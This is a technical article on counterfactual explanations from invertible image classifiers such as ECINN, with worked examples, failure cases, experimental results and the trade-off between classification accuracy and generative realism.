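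Hvilshøj and colleagues use averages because they believe that averaging many vectors from one class cancels properties unrelated to the class, such as the background or the orientation of an object. If handwritten fours and nines have the same average tilt, the tilt contributes equally to both averages, and the subtraction removes it. But if nines tilted further to the right than fours, Δ would contain some tilt, and changing a four into a nine would also tilt it to the right. The method therefore cancels only properties whose average effect on the vectors is the same in both classes, no matter how many images are averaged.

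### The tipping-point step

Hvilshøj and colleagues want to show people two counterfactual images for each input. The tipping-point counterfactual makes the smallest correction, but it may look like a mixture. In their example, a cat partway to becoming a dog may have ears that are partly pointed and partly hanging. The convincing counterfactual completes the change, but may have exaggerated features.

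For the first image, the new vector has to lie on the boundary between p and q:

wᵀ(z + αΔ) + b = 0

Solving for α gives

α₀ = −(wᵀz + b) / (wᵀΔ)

If Δ = w, this step is the projection onto the boundary that Zhuang and colleagues used. Otherwise the step still ends exactly on the boundary, but it also moves the vector parallel to the boundary. Suppose that the model's means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), so that w = (4, 0) and b = −8, and that the averages differ by Δ = (3.8, 0.8). From the vector (0, 0.3), the step size is 8/15.2, or about 0.53, and the step leads to (2, 0.72). The change in the first entry gives the two classes equal scores, while the change in the second, from 0.3 to 0.72, alters the image without affecting the scores' difference.

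The formula would fail if wᵀΔ were zero, and the step would go backwards if it were negative. Grouping the images by prediction rules out both. Every vector in group p is nearer to μ_p than to μ_q, so wᵀz + b is negative for each of them and for their average, and it is likewise positive throughout group q. Subtracting its value at group p's average from its value at group q's average gives wᵀΔ, which is therefore positive. Grouping by the true labels would not guarantee this, since a group could then contain misclassified images.

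Hvilshøj and colleagues define a tipping-point counterfactual as a point on a path of images that starts at the input. Class p must be more probable than class q before that point, equally probable at it, and less probable after it. They prove that ECINN's images satisfy this definition. This also follows from the formula, because the logit wᵀ(z + αΔ) + b rises at the constant rate wᵀΔ as α increases, so it crosses zero once, at α₀. The inverse network maps the line z + αΔ to the required path of images.

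### The convincing step

For the second image, Hvilshøj and colleagues go further along the same line:

α₁ = α₀ + 4/5 · (1 − α₀)

A step with α = 1 would move the average vector of class p to the average vector of class q. The rule sets α four fifths of the way from its value at the boundary to 1. They say this heuristic does not guarantee reaching the target class, but they observed that it worked in practice.

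One reason it can fail is that the logit for q against p at α₁, which is 0.8 · (1 − α₀) · wᵀΔ, is negative when α₀ is greater than 1. The next table leaves out other classes and uses wᵀΔ = 16, the value when Δ = w and the two means are 4 apart.

| α₀ | α₁ | Logit at α₁ | Probability of class q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 78% |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | −2.56 | 7% |

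The image in the first row starts at the mean of class p. The other two start further from the boundary, so the classifier gave their original class a higher probability. In the last row, the "convincing" step is shorter than the step to the boundary, so the label does not change.

With two classes, setting α = α₀ + t/(wᵀΔ) gives any chosen logit t exactly, so no heuristic is necessary. For an image at the mean of class p, a target probability of 95% would require α = 0.5 + 2.94/16, or about 0.68.

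The rule also differs between sources. The published conference paper uses the formula above, which equals 4/5 + α₀/5, but the first preprint had a different rule. *Flow-based counterfactuals for interpretable graph node classification* (Ohly, 2022) is a bachelor's thesis that tests ECINN on data other than images. It gives the rule as 4/5 + α₀/2. At α₀ = 0.5, the two formulas yield 0.9 and 1.05. Ohly replaced the rule with α₁ = 2α₀, which reverses the sign of the original logit. The new image then favours q over p exactly as strongly as the original favoured p over q, so the step always crosses the boundary between them.

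### When a third class is nearer

The tipping-point formula compares only the original class with the target. For example, suppose three classes have means (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), and an image has the vector (0, 0.3). The target is class 2, and for simplicity Δ = w = (4, 0). With b = −8, the original logit is −8, so α₀ = 8/16 = 0.5 and the tipping-point vector is (2, 0.3).

Its squared distance from each of the first two means is 2² + 0.3² = 4.09, so those classes are equally probable, as intended. But its squared distance from the third mean is only 0.2² = 0.04, so the classifier assigns the image to class 3.

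| α | Vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.3) | 88% | Below 0.1% | 12% |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.3) | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| 0.9 | (3.6, 0.3) | 0.1% | 76% | 24% |

The middle image still meets the definition of a tipping-point counterfactual, which mentions only two classes. But a viewer who took it for an image between classes 1 and 2 would misunderstand the classifier, which gives class 3 the highest probability from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75. At the convincing step, α₁ = 0.9, the classifier does predict class 2, with a probability of 76%. Whether that is high enough is debatable, because a convincing counterfactual must make the target class far more probable than every other class.

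Class 3 wins in this example because its mean lies almost on the line between the other two. If the three means formed an equilateral triangle, the point halfway between two of them would be farther from the third mean than from those two, and class 3 would not win. Trained networks may have either arrangement. In the digit experiments below, the probabilities printed with the images are for the convincing counterfactuals, so they don't show how often a third class won at the tipping point.

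One can avoid the problem without a search. The logit of q against each rival class r changes at the constant rate (μ_q − μ_r)ᵀΔ, so one can solve for the α at which q becomes as probable as r. If all the rates are positive, q is the most probable class beyond the largest of these values. In the example, q (class 2) becomes as probable as class 1 at α = 0.5 and as class 3 at α = 0.753, so any step longer than 0.753 reaches class 2.

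### Digits with a known answer

For their experiments, Hvilshøj and colleagues used IB-INN, an invertible classifier by Ardizzone and colleagues. Its training loss has a weight β that sets the balance between classifying and generating, and they found that values close to 1 worked well.

They first built a dataset, FakeMNIST, in which they knew which pixels ought to change. They gave each MNIST image of a handwritten digit a random new label and marked that label with a white dot in one of the top ten pixels of the left-hand column. Label 5, for example, has its dot in the sixth pixel. The digit carries no information about the label, so only ten of the image's 784 pixels matter.

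In the examples Hvilshøj and colleagues show, the digit looks the same in all the counterfactuals. The dot disappears at the tipping point and reappears at the target's position in the convincing image. They say that a picture without a dot fits the idea of equally probable classes. But the formula makes only two of the ten classes equally probable. If all ten means were 4 apart, then at the point halfway between the means of these two classes, each of the other eight would be about 2% as probable as either of them.

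Later the same year, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, evaluated the convincing images over the whole test set, with a random target class for each image. All the images changed class. The paper describes this score as the share of images that reached their target, but its formula counts any change of class, including a change to a third class. A second classifier, trained separately on the same labels, assigned 99.98% of the images to the same class as the first. Another network, trained to recognise the digits, gave practically the same output before and after the change, which supports the impression that the digits stayed intact.

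The pixels did change a little, though. Hvilshøj and colleagues measured the size of a change by adding the sum of the absolute pixel differences to the Euclidean distance, and the average was 6.81. If black is 0 and white is 1, removing one white dot and adding another accounts for 2 + √2, or 3.41, of that. If the rest came from faint changes spread over the picture, each pixel would change by about 0.004, or one of the 255 brightness steps, which is too little to see.

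### Handwritten digits and faces

On ordinary MNIST, the shape of the digit determines the class, so a counterfactual has to change that shape. Hvilshøj and colleagues turned a 3 into each of the other nine digits. At the tipping point, many of the results could be read as either digit. The convincing images were recognisable as the target digit, and the classifier gave that digit a probability that rounds to 1.000 in each case.

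They also checked whether the step preserves a writer's style. When they turned nine different digits into zeros, a narrow, slanted 1 became a narrow, slanted 0. When they turned nine fours into nines, the strokes kept their thickness. One would expect this if averaging had removed stroke thickness and slant from Δ. The evidence is a set of displayed examples, although they report consistent results across the test images.

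For comparison, they generated counterfactuals with Wachter's search and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise that guides the search towards a typical member of the target class. The first often produced scattered white pixels, and the second often produced blurred digits. In the later evaluation, Hvilshøj and colleagues again used a second classifier to label the images that had changed class. The two classifiers agreed on 93% of ECINN's images, compared with 73% for Wachter's method and 38% for Van Looveren and Klaise's. ECINN's changes were about six times as large as those made by Wachter's method.

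These figures favour ECINN, but it explained an invertible network, while the other two methods explained an ordinary convolutional network. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that this difference in architecture may have contributed to the results.

The third dataset, CelebA-HQ, contains celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person is smiling. Hvilshøj and colleagues trained networks on several of these labels. They show five frowning faces that ECINN made smile and five smiling faces that it made frown, each with a probability above 99.99% for the target class. Hair, skin colour and background looked the same, but the network had trouble opening and closing mouths.

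The later evaluation used the makeup label and faces of 64 by 64 pixels. The convincing step changed the predicted label of 99.26% of the images, compared with 96% for Wachter's method and 81% for Van Looveren and Klaise's. The label is binary, so interference from a third class cannot explain the remaining 0.74%. For those faces, either α₀ was greater than 1, so the step stopped short of the boundary, or numerical errors changed the score. Applying the tipping-point formula would have identified the first kind of failure before the network generated an image.

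A second classifier agreed with the first on 90% of the faces that had changed label, compared with 83% for Wachter's method. Since two classifiers also disagree on some unaltered photographs, not every disagreement is evidence of a bad counterfactual.

### A test outside images

Ohly tested the averaging more directly, on artificial data in which he knew the relevant features. The data formed a graph, a set of items with links between them. Each item had a list of numerical features and belonged to one of five classes. Each class had its own random set of features that tended to be close to 1, and all the others were close to −1. A feature was relevant to a counterfactual if it was in the target class's set but not the original class's, or if it was in the original class's set but not the target's and was close to 1 in that item. A feature counted as changed if its sign flipped.

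ECINN's tipping-point counterfactuals changed 16.5% of the relevant features and 0.0037% of the irrelevant ones. Ohly's longer step, 2α₀, raised these figures to 43.7% and 0.025%. Wachter's search on the same classifier changed 10.9% of the relevant features and 7.9% of the irrelevant ones. It succeeded within 300 steps for only two thirds of the items. When Ohly removed the links from the data, the search succeeded for every item but still changed 4% of the irrelevant features.

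So ECINN was much more selective here, although the irrelevant features still moved slightly, by 0.14 on average for the longer step, without changing sign. The data suited the method, because a feature that belongs to both classes' sets, or to neither, has the same distribution in both classes, so averaging cancels it. Irrelevant features in photographs rarely match this closely between classes, since properties such as makeup and lipstick tend to occur together.

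### Running times

Hvilshøj and colleagues timed the three methods on MNIST, one image at a time, on a single GPU. They ran the two competing methods with default settings.

| Method | Average time per counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 21.64 seconds |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 16.85 seconds |
| ECINN | 0.0025 seconds |

ECINN generated each counterfactual more than 6,000 times as fast as either competitor, and in well under a tenth of a second, the paper's limit for interactive use. Computing the class averages took another five seconds, but this was needed only once for the whole dataset. Even including this step, ECINN could have produced thousands of counterfactuals in the time either competitor needed for one.

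The speed comparison leaves out training the invertible network, which anyone who already has an ordinary classifier would still need to do. A step along w is just as fast, so the speed doesn't depend on using class averages. In *CeFlow*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) applied the step between class means to tabular data, but they searched a range of values for α instead of solving for it.

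## What counts as the nearest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues asked for a counterfactual that changes the input as little as possible, and a step along the weight vector seems to provide one. Zhuang and colleagues justify their projection by noting that, for a linear classifier, it leads to the nearest point on the boundary. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the same step on ordinary classifiers and train a separate generator to turn the new feature vector into an image. They treat the boundary as a mirror and move the feature vector either to the mirror's surface, where the two classes are equally probable, or to the vector's reflection, where the two probabilities are swapped.

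Both points are the closest in feature space with those probabilities, but they don't necessarily give the closest images. Distance in feature space also depends on how the network arranges its features, which the classifier's predictions don't determine.

### The shortest step in latent space

Suppose that the logit has to rise by c, and let v be any latent step that achieves this, so that wᵀv = c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of wᵀv is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths:

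|c| = |wᵀv| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖

Every such step is therefore at least |c|/‖w‖ long. The step αw with α = c/‖w‖² has exactly this length. Equality holds only if v is parallel to w, so no other step is as short.

In the toy example, the logit has to rise by 2 and ‖w‖ = √5, so the shortest step is the earlier one, (0.4, 0.8), with length 2/√5, or about 0.894. The steps (2, 0) and (0, 1) reach the boundary too, but they are longer, with lengths 2 and 1. ECINN's step between class averages is also longer than necessary unless the averages differ exactly in the direction of w.

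The reflection is twice as far away as the boundary, and the same proof covers it with c set to minus twice the original logit. The formula printed in *Looking in the Mirror* reaches these points only if the difference between the two classes' weight vectors has length 1. Otherwise, one also has to divide the step by that length.

### The smallest change to the image

The inverse network stretches some latent directions more than others, so the shortest latent step may not produce the smallest change in the image. In the toy example, that step moves the point (1, −1) to (1.4, −1.16), a distance of about 0.43. The decision boundary in input space is the curve x₂ = (3 − x₁)/2 − x₁², and its nearest point to (1, −1) is about (1.32, −0.90), only 0.33 away.

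| Point on the boundary | Distance between input points | Distance in latent space |
|---|---|---|
| (1.40, −1.16) | 0.43 | 0.894 |
| (1.32, −0.90) | 0.33 | 0.899 |

With real images, minimising the distance in pixels tends to produce adversarial perturbations. When Chowdhury and colleagues trained their generator with a penalty on the pixel difference between the original and the counterfactual, it began to return images that looked like the original but contained imperceptible noise that changed the label. They replaced this penalty with one that encourages the ratio of distances between images to match the ratio between their feature vectors. For example, if the new feature vector is twice as far from that of a real target image as from the original's, the new image should also be about twice as far from the target image as from the original.

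*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to the choice of distance and describes how to measure a latent step by its effect on the image. If J is the Jacobian of φ⁻¹, a small latent step v changes the image by Jv, so the squared distance in pixels is vᵀJᵀJv. The matrix JᵀJ is called a pullback metric.

Among small latent steps that raise the logit by the same amount, a multiple of (JᵀJ)⁻¹w changes the pixels least. The inverse network maps this step to an image change along the logit's pixel gradient. In the toy example, a step along w initially moves the point in the direction (1, 0), while the gradient is (5, 2) and corresponds to the latent direction (5, 12). Requiring the smallest pixel change therefore means following the pixel gradient, the method that produced adversarial perturbations.

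Zaher and colleagues propose a different distance, which compares images by the features of a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations, because such features match human judgements of similarity better than pixels do. Their method uses a pretrained image generator to connect the code of the original image to that of a real image from the target class, then shortens the path between them under this distance. It then lets the endpoint move and repeatedly replaces it with the closest point on the path that already has the target label. They report better results than earlier latent-space methods on three image datasets.

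Zaher and colleagues agree with Browne and Swift that keeping counterfactuals among realistic images is not enough to separate explanations from adversarial attacks, because some realistic images are adversarial too. Browne and Swift concluded that no distance measure could separate them either, but Zaher and colleagues think a suitable one can.

One could also use the new distance with an invertible classifier. The best small step would then be a multiple of G⁻¹w, where G is the matrix that defines the size of latent steps using the robust network's features. But the counterfactual would also depend on the robust network's measure of similarity, so the viewer could no longer attribute every change to the classifier alone.

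### Rescaling the features without changing a prediction

Even if everyone agreed to measure distance in latent space, the classifier's predictions would not determine the answer. Let A be any invertible matrix. Replace the network φ with Aφ, which multiplies each feature vector by A, and replace w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The logit of every image stays the same:

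(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAφ(x) + b = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ(x) + b = wᵀφ(x) + b

The new network is still invertible and agrees with the old one on every image. Its counterfactuals differ, however. A step along the new weight vector leads to Aφ(x) + αA⁻ᵀw. Multiplying by A⁻¹ converts this back to the old coordinates:

φ(x) + α(AᵀA)⁻¹w

The direction is now (AᵀA)⁻¹w instead of w. In the toy example, doubling either entry of the feature vector is enough to move the counterfactual a long way:

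| Change to the features | Weight vector | New vector in the old coordinates | Counterfactual point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | (1.40, 0.80) | (1.40, −1.16) |
| Second entry doubled | (1, 1) | (2.00, 0.50) | (2.00, −3.50) |
| First entry doubled | (0.5, 2) | (1.12, 0.94) | (1.12, −0.31) |

All three points have a logit of 0, and each is the nearest point on the boundary in its own network's latent space.

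In fact, any point on the boundary can be the nearest one. Take an image with a negative logit and let v be the latent step to whichever boundary point one likes, so that wᵀv is positive. Let P be the matrix that removes a vector's component along w, and define

M = vvᵀ/(wᵀv) + P

Then Mw = v, because P sends w to zero. M is also symmetric and positive definite, so it equals (AᵀA)⁻¹ for some invertible A. With this A, the step along the weight vector ends at the chosen point.

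The training loss allows this freedom in the network of Zhuang and colleagues, because they trained it only to classify and A does not affect the classification loss. The network of Sixt and colleagues has the same freedom, even though they also used a generative loss. If the 46 layers between the classifier's features and the generative loss began by multiplying by A⁻¹, the final output and both losses would stay the same.

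Applying the generative loss directly to z removes the problem. If the vectors z follow a standard Gaussian, the vectors Az have covariance AAᵀ, so they follow the same Gaussian only if A is a rotation or a reflection. In that case AᵀA is the identity matrix and the counterfactual stays the same. ECINN also restricts A to rotations and reflections, because it models each class as a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

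### A Gaussian leaves another freedom

A Gaussian latent distribution rules out rescaling, but not a rotation whose angle varies across latent space. Each vector z has a position t = wᵀz/‖w‖ along w and a component u perpendicular to w. A second network could compute z in the same way, then rotate u by an angle that depends on t. This is like twisting a stack of cards around a central rod, where each card turns by its own angle but stays at the same height.

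The rotation preserves the length of z, so the Gaussian density stays the same. It also preserves volumes, so the determinant in the change-of-variables formula does not change. The logit depends only on t, which the rotation does not affect. The two networks therefore give every image the same density and score, and they would generate new images with the same frequencies. Comparing their accuracy, probabilities or likelihoods could not distinguish them.

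Their counterfactuals can still differ. In a three-dimensional latent space, let w = (1, 0, 0), b = 0 and the angle be 90t degrees. Suppose the first network maps an image to t = −1 and u = (1, 0), so its logit is −1. A step that raises the logit to 1 moves t to 1 and leaves u at (1, 0).

The second network rotates u by −90 degrees at t = −1, so it represents the same image with (0, −1). The step raises t to 1 and leaves (0, −1) unchanged. At t = 1 the rotation is +90 degrees, and running the network backwards undoes it, which turns (0, −1) into (−1, 0). In the first network's coordinates, the first counterfactual is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (1, −1, 0). Both have the same logit and density.

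Suppose the first entry of u encoded the background colour, with 1 for blue and −1 for red. One network would keep the background blue and the other would turn it red, although the classifier ignores the background in both. A viewer who saw only the second counterfactual might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the background.

Giving each class its own Gaussian doesn't remove this freedom to rotate the feature vectors. With two classes, ECINN's class means lie on a line parallel to w, and rotating the vectors around that line changes neither class's density. The rotation also leaves the average feature vectors unchanged, because the components perpendicular to the line still average to zero. With the ten MNIST digit classes, the means span at most nine of the 784 dimensions, leaving at least 775 for rotation.

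### The same problem in independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources, such as the voices of several speakers, from observations that mix them. ICA researchers have long studied when the observations determine the sources, a property called identifiability. If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, the observations are not enough to determine the sources. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) credits Darmois with a 1952 construction that demonstrates this, and adds that the problem is worse when the sources are Gaussian.

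The simplest problem with Gaussian sources is that rotating them all by a fixed angle doesn't change their distribution, as *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains. A fixed rotation doesn't affect counterfactuals because the weight vector rotates with the features. The varying rotation above is a more general measure-preserving automorphism, a map from latent space to itself that leaves the distribution of the vectors unchanged. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) notes that applying such a map to the output of any nonlinear ICA solution gives another solution, so there are infinitely many.

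Choosing a different distribution for z would not help. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes how to convert independent sources with any smooth distribution to Gaussians one by one, rotate them, and convert them back. It also cites identifiability results for sources that are independent given another variable, such as a class label, but these results require the labels to change the distribution in enough ways. ECINN's labels only shift the mean, which still allows rotation around the line between the means.

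A counterfactual requires only the right path through latent space as the logit changes. This is a weaker requirement than identifiability in ICA, where the goal is to recover every source. The twisted network shows that a Gaussian latent distribution and a fixed classifier don't determine even this path.

### Whether architecture and training settle the matter

The architecture of normalising flows allows the twist, even if real networks cannot learn every possible function. Once the features have been aligned with w, three extra layers are enough to produce the rotation in the example. They rotate two numbers by shifting the first by a multiple of the second, then the second by a multiple of the first, then the first again. The multiples depend on t, and each shift is an additive coupling layer. Training may still favour other solutions.

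Stricter limits on the network can help. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses assumptions about the structure of the mixing to exclude rotations. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) considers limiting the type of function, such as to maps that preserve volumes or to conformal maps, which preserve angles. The twist preserves volumes, so the first limit would not exclude it. Requiring a conformal network would exclude the twist but defeat the purpose of the method, because such a network stretches all directions equally at any given point, and a step along w would therefore start in the direction of the pixel gradient.

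Training probably favours some arrangements over others, because networks learn by many small adjustments from a random start and the loss doesn't reward a twist. In ECINN's displayed digits, stroke thickness and slant mostly stayed the same after the step, which a strong twist in those features would have prevented. A weaker twist, or one in less noticeable features, could still go undetected. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture from several random starts and compare the counterfactuals for the same image. If the same attributes changed each time, the remaining freedom would matter little in practice.

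### Changing the image without changing the score

Any latent step perpendicular to w produces an isofactual, whose logit equals the original's. In the toy example, (2, −1) is one such direction. Moving half a step along it from (1, 0) gives (2, −0.5), which corresponds to the point (2, −4.5), where the logit is still −2.

In a network for images there are over a hundred thousand such directions, and most of them would mean little to a viewer. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, in *Interpretability Through Invertibility* (2020), select directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. To keep the logit fixed, one can first subtract each feature vector's component along w:

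z − (wᵀz / ‖w‖²)w

PCA on these remainders gives directions perpendicular to w. Moving along one of them should change something that varies a lot between real images but does not affect the classifier, such as the pose of an animal.

This selection also depends on the coordinates. If the features followed a standard Gaussian exactly, they would vary equally in all directions, and PCA would give no basis for choosing among them. PCA works better on features from an intermediate layer, where the variances can differ. But rescaling those features with a matrix A can change which directions vary most.

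The full set of images that share a logit depends only on the classifier, not on the coordinates, so rescaling or twisting the features leaves it unchanged. An isofactual is therefore always a correct example of a change the classifier does not distinguish, even if another network with the same predictions would have led to a different example.

### Different contents with identical logits

Images that share a logit can be surprisingly varied. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues explored such images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using an invertible network whose first outputs are the logits, ten for MNIST and a thousand for ImageNet. The classifier ignores the other outputs. The network misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet images, about as many as the standard designs VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

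Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network backwards from the combination. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first. For example, the digit in an MNIST image could change completely while all ten logits stayed the same. They call this excessive invariance, because the classifier fails to respond to changes that matter to a person.

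The same pictures are also failed counterfactuals. Each can be made by replacing the second image's logits with those of the first. This is the shortest latent step that produces the new logits, since it changes no other output. The classifier's prediction changes as intended, but the picture still shows the second image's content. Jacobsen and colleagues make a similar point about adversarial examples, arguing that such a picture can show too much sensitivity or too little, depending on which of the two images it is compared with.

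Invertibility does not cause the problem. Jacobsen and colleagues used a gradient search to find pictures like these for a ResNet152, which is not invertible, although the logits matched only approximately. They blame the usual classification loss, which rewards the network for putting enough information into the logits to predict the label but not for removing label information from the other outputs. In one of their networks, a second classifier given only those other outputs predicted the label better than the logits did.

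One remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the network's unused outputs, while training the network to make this impossible. A generative loss on those outputs is also added. After this training, changing the unused outputs of an MNIST image altered only the style of the digit. Changing the digit itself required changing the logits, as one would want for counterfactuals.

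They also tested the remedy on digits with an extra pixel whose position revealed the label. With the usual loss, their invertible network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 57% of test images without the pixel. The new loss reduced this to 35%, so the network still relied on the pixel to some extent. For a classifier like this, an isofactual with a different digit and the same pixel would look strange, but it would correctly show that the classifier makes little use of the digit.

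## What makes a counterfactual image realistic

An invertible network turns every latent vector into an image, but its architecture does not make that image look like a photograph. How realistic the image looks depends on the generative loss, and giving this loss more weight in training usually makes the network a worse classifier.

### How the generative loss fills latent space

For a flow with a standard Gaussian in latent space, the generative loss for an image x is, apart from a constant,

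½‖φ(x)‖² − log |det ∂φ/∂x|

This is the negative of the log-density from the change-of-variables formula. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* that the determinant term lets the vectors of real images occupy the whole latent space. A step within the region that real images occupy therefore tends to end near the vector of a real image.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are single numbers instead of images. Of the real examples, 49.5% are spread evenly between −1.5 and −0.5 and belong to class 1, another 49.5% are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and belong to class 2, and the remaining 1% fall in the gap. A network trained only to classify could use φ(x) = x, because the sign of x is enough to separate the classes. The vector 3 would then decode to 3, which is unlike any real example.

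A flow that maps these examples to a standard Gaussian has to spread each class over almost half of the Gaussian and squeeze the gap between the classes into the interval from −0.0125 to 0.0125. The vector 3 now decodes to 1.497, a typical member of class 2. Almost all other vectors decode to plausible numbers too.

The tipping point is an exception. If the classifier's boundary is at z = 0, the tipping-point counterfactual is x = 0, in the middle of the gap. The Gaussian density is highest at z = 0, but φ shrinks distances in the gap by a factor of about 40, so the density of x = 0 is only about a fiftieth of the density within either class. Because φ⁻¹ is continuous, the path from one class to the other has to cross the gap. So when two classes of images have few real examples between them, a tipping-point counterfactual will probably look like a mixture of the two, even if the flow fits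 the data perfectly.

### The information bottleneck loss

ECINN's networks learn with a loss from Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning features that reveal as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about everything else in the input. Training minimises

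I(X, Z) − β · I(Y, Z)

Here X is the image, Y its label and Z its feature vector. I is the mutual information, the average amount of information one quantity gives about another. A larger β gives more weight to predicting the label.

For an invertible network, the mutual information I(X, Z) between an image and its feature vector is infinite, because the vector determines every pixel value to unlimited precision. Ardizzone and colleagues make it finite by adding slight Gaussian noise ε to the image before it enters the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, the vector determines each value to about one part in a thousand, or roughly ten bits. Making the noise ten times weaker would add 3.3 bits per value regardless of what the network had learned, so they leave this contribution out of the loss.

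What remains of I(X, Z) is a generative loss:

L_X = −log Σ_k P(k) · N(z; μ_k) − log |det ∂φ/∂x|

The vector z is φ(x + ε), and N(z; μ_k) is its density under the Gaussian of class k. L_X rewards the network for placing the image somewhere under the combined Gaussians, but ignores which class the image belongs to. The label enters through

L_Y = log P(y | x + ε)

the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class y. The complete loss is L_X − β · L_Y.

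With β = 1, the sum over classes in L_X cancels the same sum in L_Y, leaving the usual loss for a flow with one Gaussian per class. This loss draws each vector towards the mean of its own class but does not push it away from the other means, so the classes tend to collapse onto each other.

β has to be much larger because L_X and L_Y differ so much in size. Guessing among ten equally likely classes gives an L_Y of log 10, or 2.3. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so improving the density by only 0.001 bits per value changes L_X by almost as much. With β = 1, slightly improving the density can reduce the loss more than learning to tell the classes apart. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore divide L_X by the number of values and write γ for β divided by the same number. For these images, γ = 1 corresponds to β = 3,072.

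Training also uses slightly softened labels, because with hard labels the class means drift further and further apart. This drift makes training unstable and would lengthen the step a counterfactual has to take between the means.

### What the generative loss costs in accuracy

Ardizzone and colleagues trained networks of equal size on CIFAR-10 and evaluated their density estimates in bits per value, the average number of bits needed to encode each pixel value with the model. Fewer bits mean a better density estimate. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 brightness levels would need 8 bits.

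| Training | Classification error | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Only L_X | – | 4.80 |
| Usual class-conditional loss (β = 1) | 61.75% | 4.81 |
| Both parts, γ = 1 | 10.27% | 5.25 |
| Only L_Y | 8.72% | 17.27 |
| ResNet, not invertible | 6.51% | – |

They put the loss from using γ = 1 at 10% in both measures compared with the extremes. That is right for the density, but the error rate rose by 18%, from 8.72% to 10.27%. This is still a modest increase for a network that models images almost as well as a pure flow. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a network with γ = 0.1 achieved 4.94 bits per value but misclassified 42.57% of the images. The error rate was 33.78% for training with L_Y alone and 29.27% for a ResNet.

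The effect was also visible when Ardizzone and colleagues moved between the vectors of two test images. Networks with a low γ produced plausible intermediate images, but the images became steadily worse as γ increased. Images generated from random vectors deteriorated even faster, and there were signs that the vectors of real images lay some distance from the class means around which they drew the random vectors. A counterfactual starts at the vector of a real image, so it may still look acceptable when random images from the same network do not.

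An unrealistic image can also be informative. For the frog class, one network generated only textures, which Ardizzone and colleagues take as a sign that it recognises frogs by their texture alone. A counterfactual image that shows only frog texture might then accurately show the feature the network uses to identify frogs.

The trade-off is harsher on ImageNet. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained invertible networks with the same loss and matched their design as closely as possible to ResNet-50. The invertible networks needed about twice the parameters and computation of ResNet-50. In this table, β again includes a scaling factor, so the classes do not collapse at β = 1.

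| β | Accuracy | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 |
| Only L_Y | 76.27% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – |

An invertible classifier can come within about one percentage point of ResNet-50's accuracy, but only if it models images poorly. With β = 8 or more, its density is worse than that of a model that assigns equal probability to every brightness level. The network with β = 1 models images much better but loses ten points of accuracy. Realistic counterfactuals for a thousand classes would therefore require explaining a noticeably less accurate classifier.

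The generative loss also made the probability chosen for a counterfactual more accurate when it was close to 100%, though still too optimistic. When the network with β = 1 was at least 99.7% confident, it was wrong 3.9 times as often as that confidence implied, compared with 5.1 times for the network trained with L_Y alone and 6.8 times for ResNet-50.

### ECINN's accuracy and its trouble with mouths

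For the yes-or-no labels in CelebA-HQ, the loss in accuracy was small. Hvilshøj and colleagues compared their networks with Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier:

| Label | Error of the invertible network | Error of Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 7.42% | 6.62% |
| High cheekbones | 14.38% | 13.74% |
| Lipstick | 4.87% | 5.70% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.68% | 10.84% |

The invertible network even did better than Inception-V3 on lipstick. But Inception-V3 used 224 by 224 pixel images, while the invertible networks used much smaller ones, and Hvilshøj and colleagues did not tune Inception-V3's training settings. The figures therefore don't isolate how much invertibility or the generative loss worsens classification. On MNIST, the invertible network misclassified 0.85% of the digits.

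They used β = 1 for the faces and about 1.4 for the digits. These values are probably γ in Ardizzone and colleagues' notation, since the training code came from that group and an unscaled β of 1 would have made the classes collapse. To illustrate the trade-off, they trained several networks with different values of β and used each to turn the same digits into threes. They report that β had opposite effects on the quality of the counterfactuals and on accuracy, but they did not measure quality across these networks.

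This balance did not always produce realistic faces. Besides the trouble with mouths, some of the convincing counterfactuals had small flaws at the edge of the picture. The classifier still assigned the target class a probability close to 1 for every displayed face, so a high probability does not guarantee a realistic image. Mouths may be difficult because opening one requires adding teeth and shadows, whereas makeup mainly recolours what is already there.

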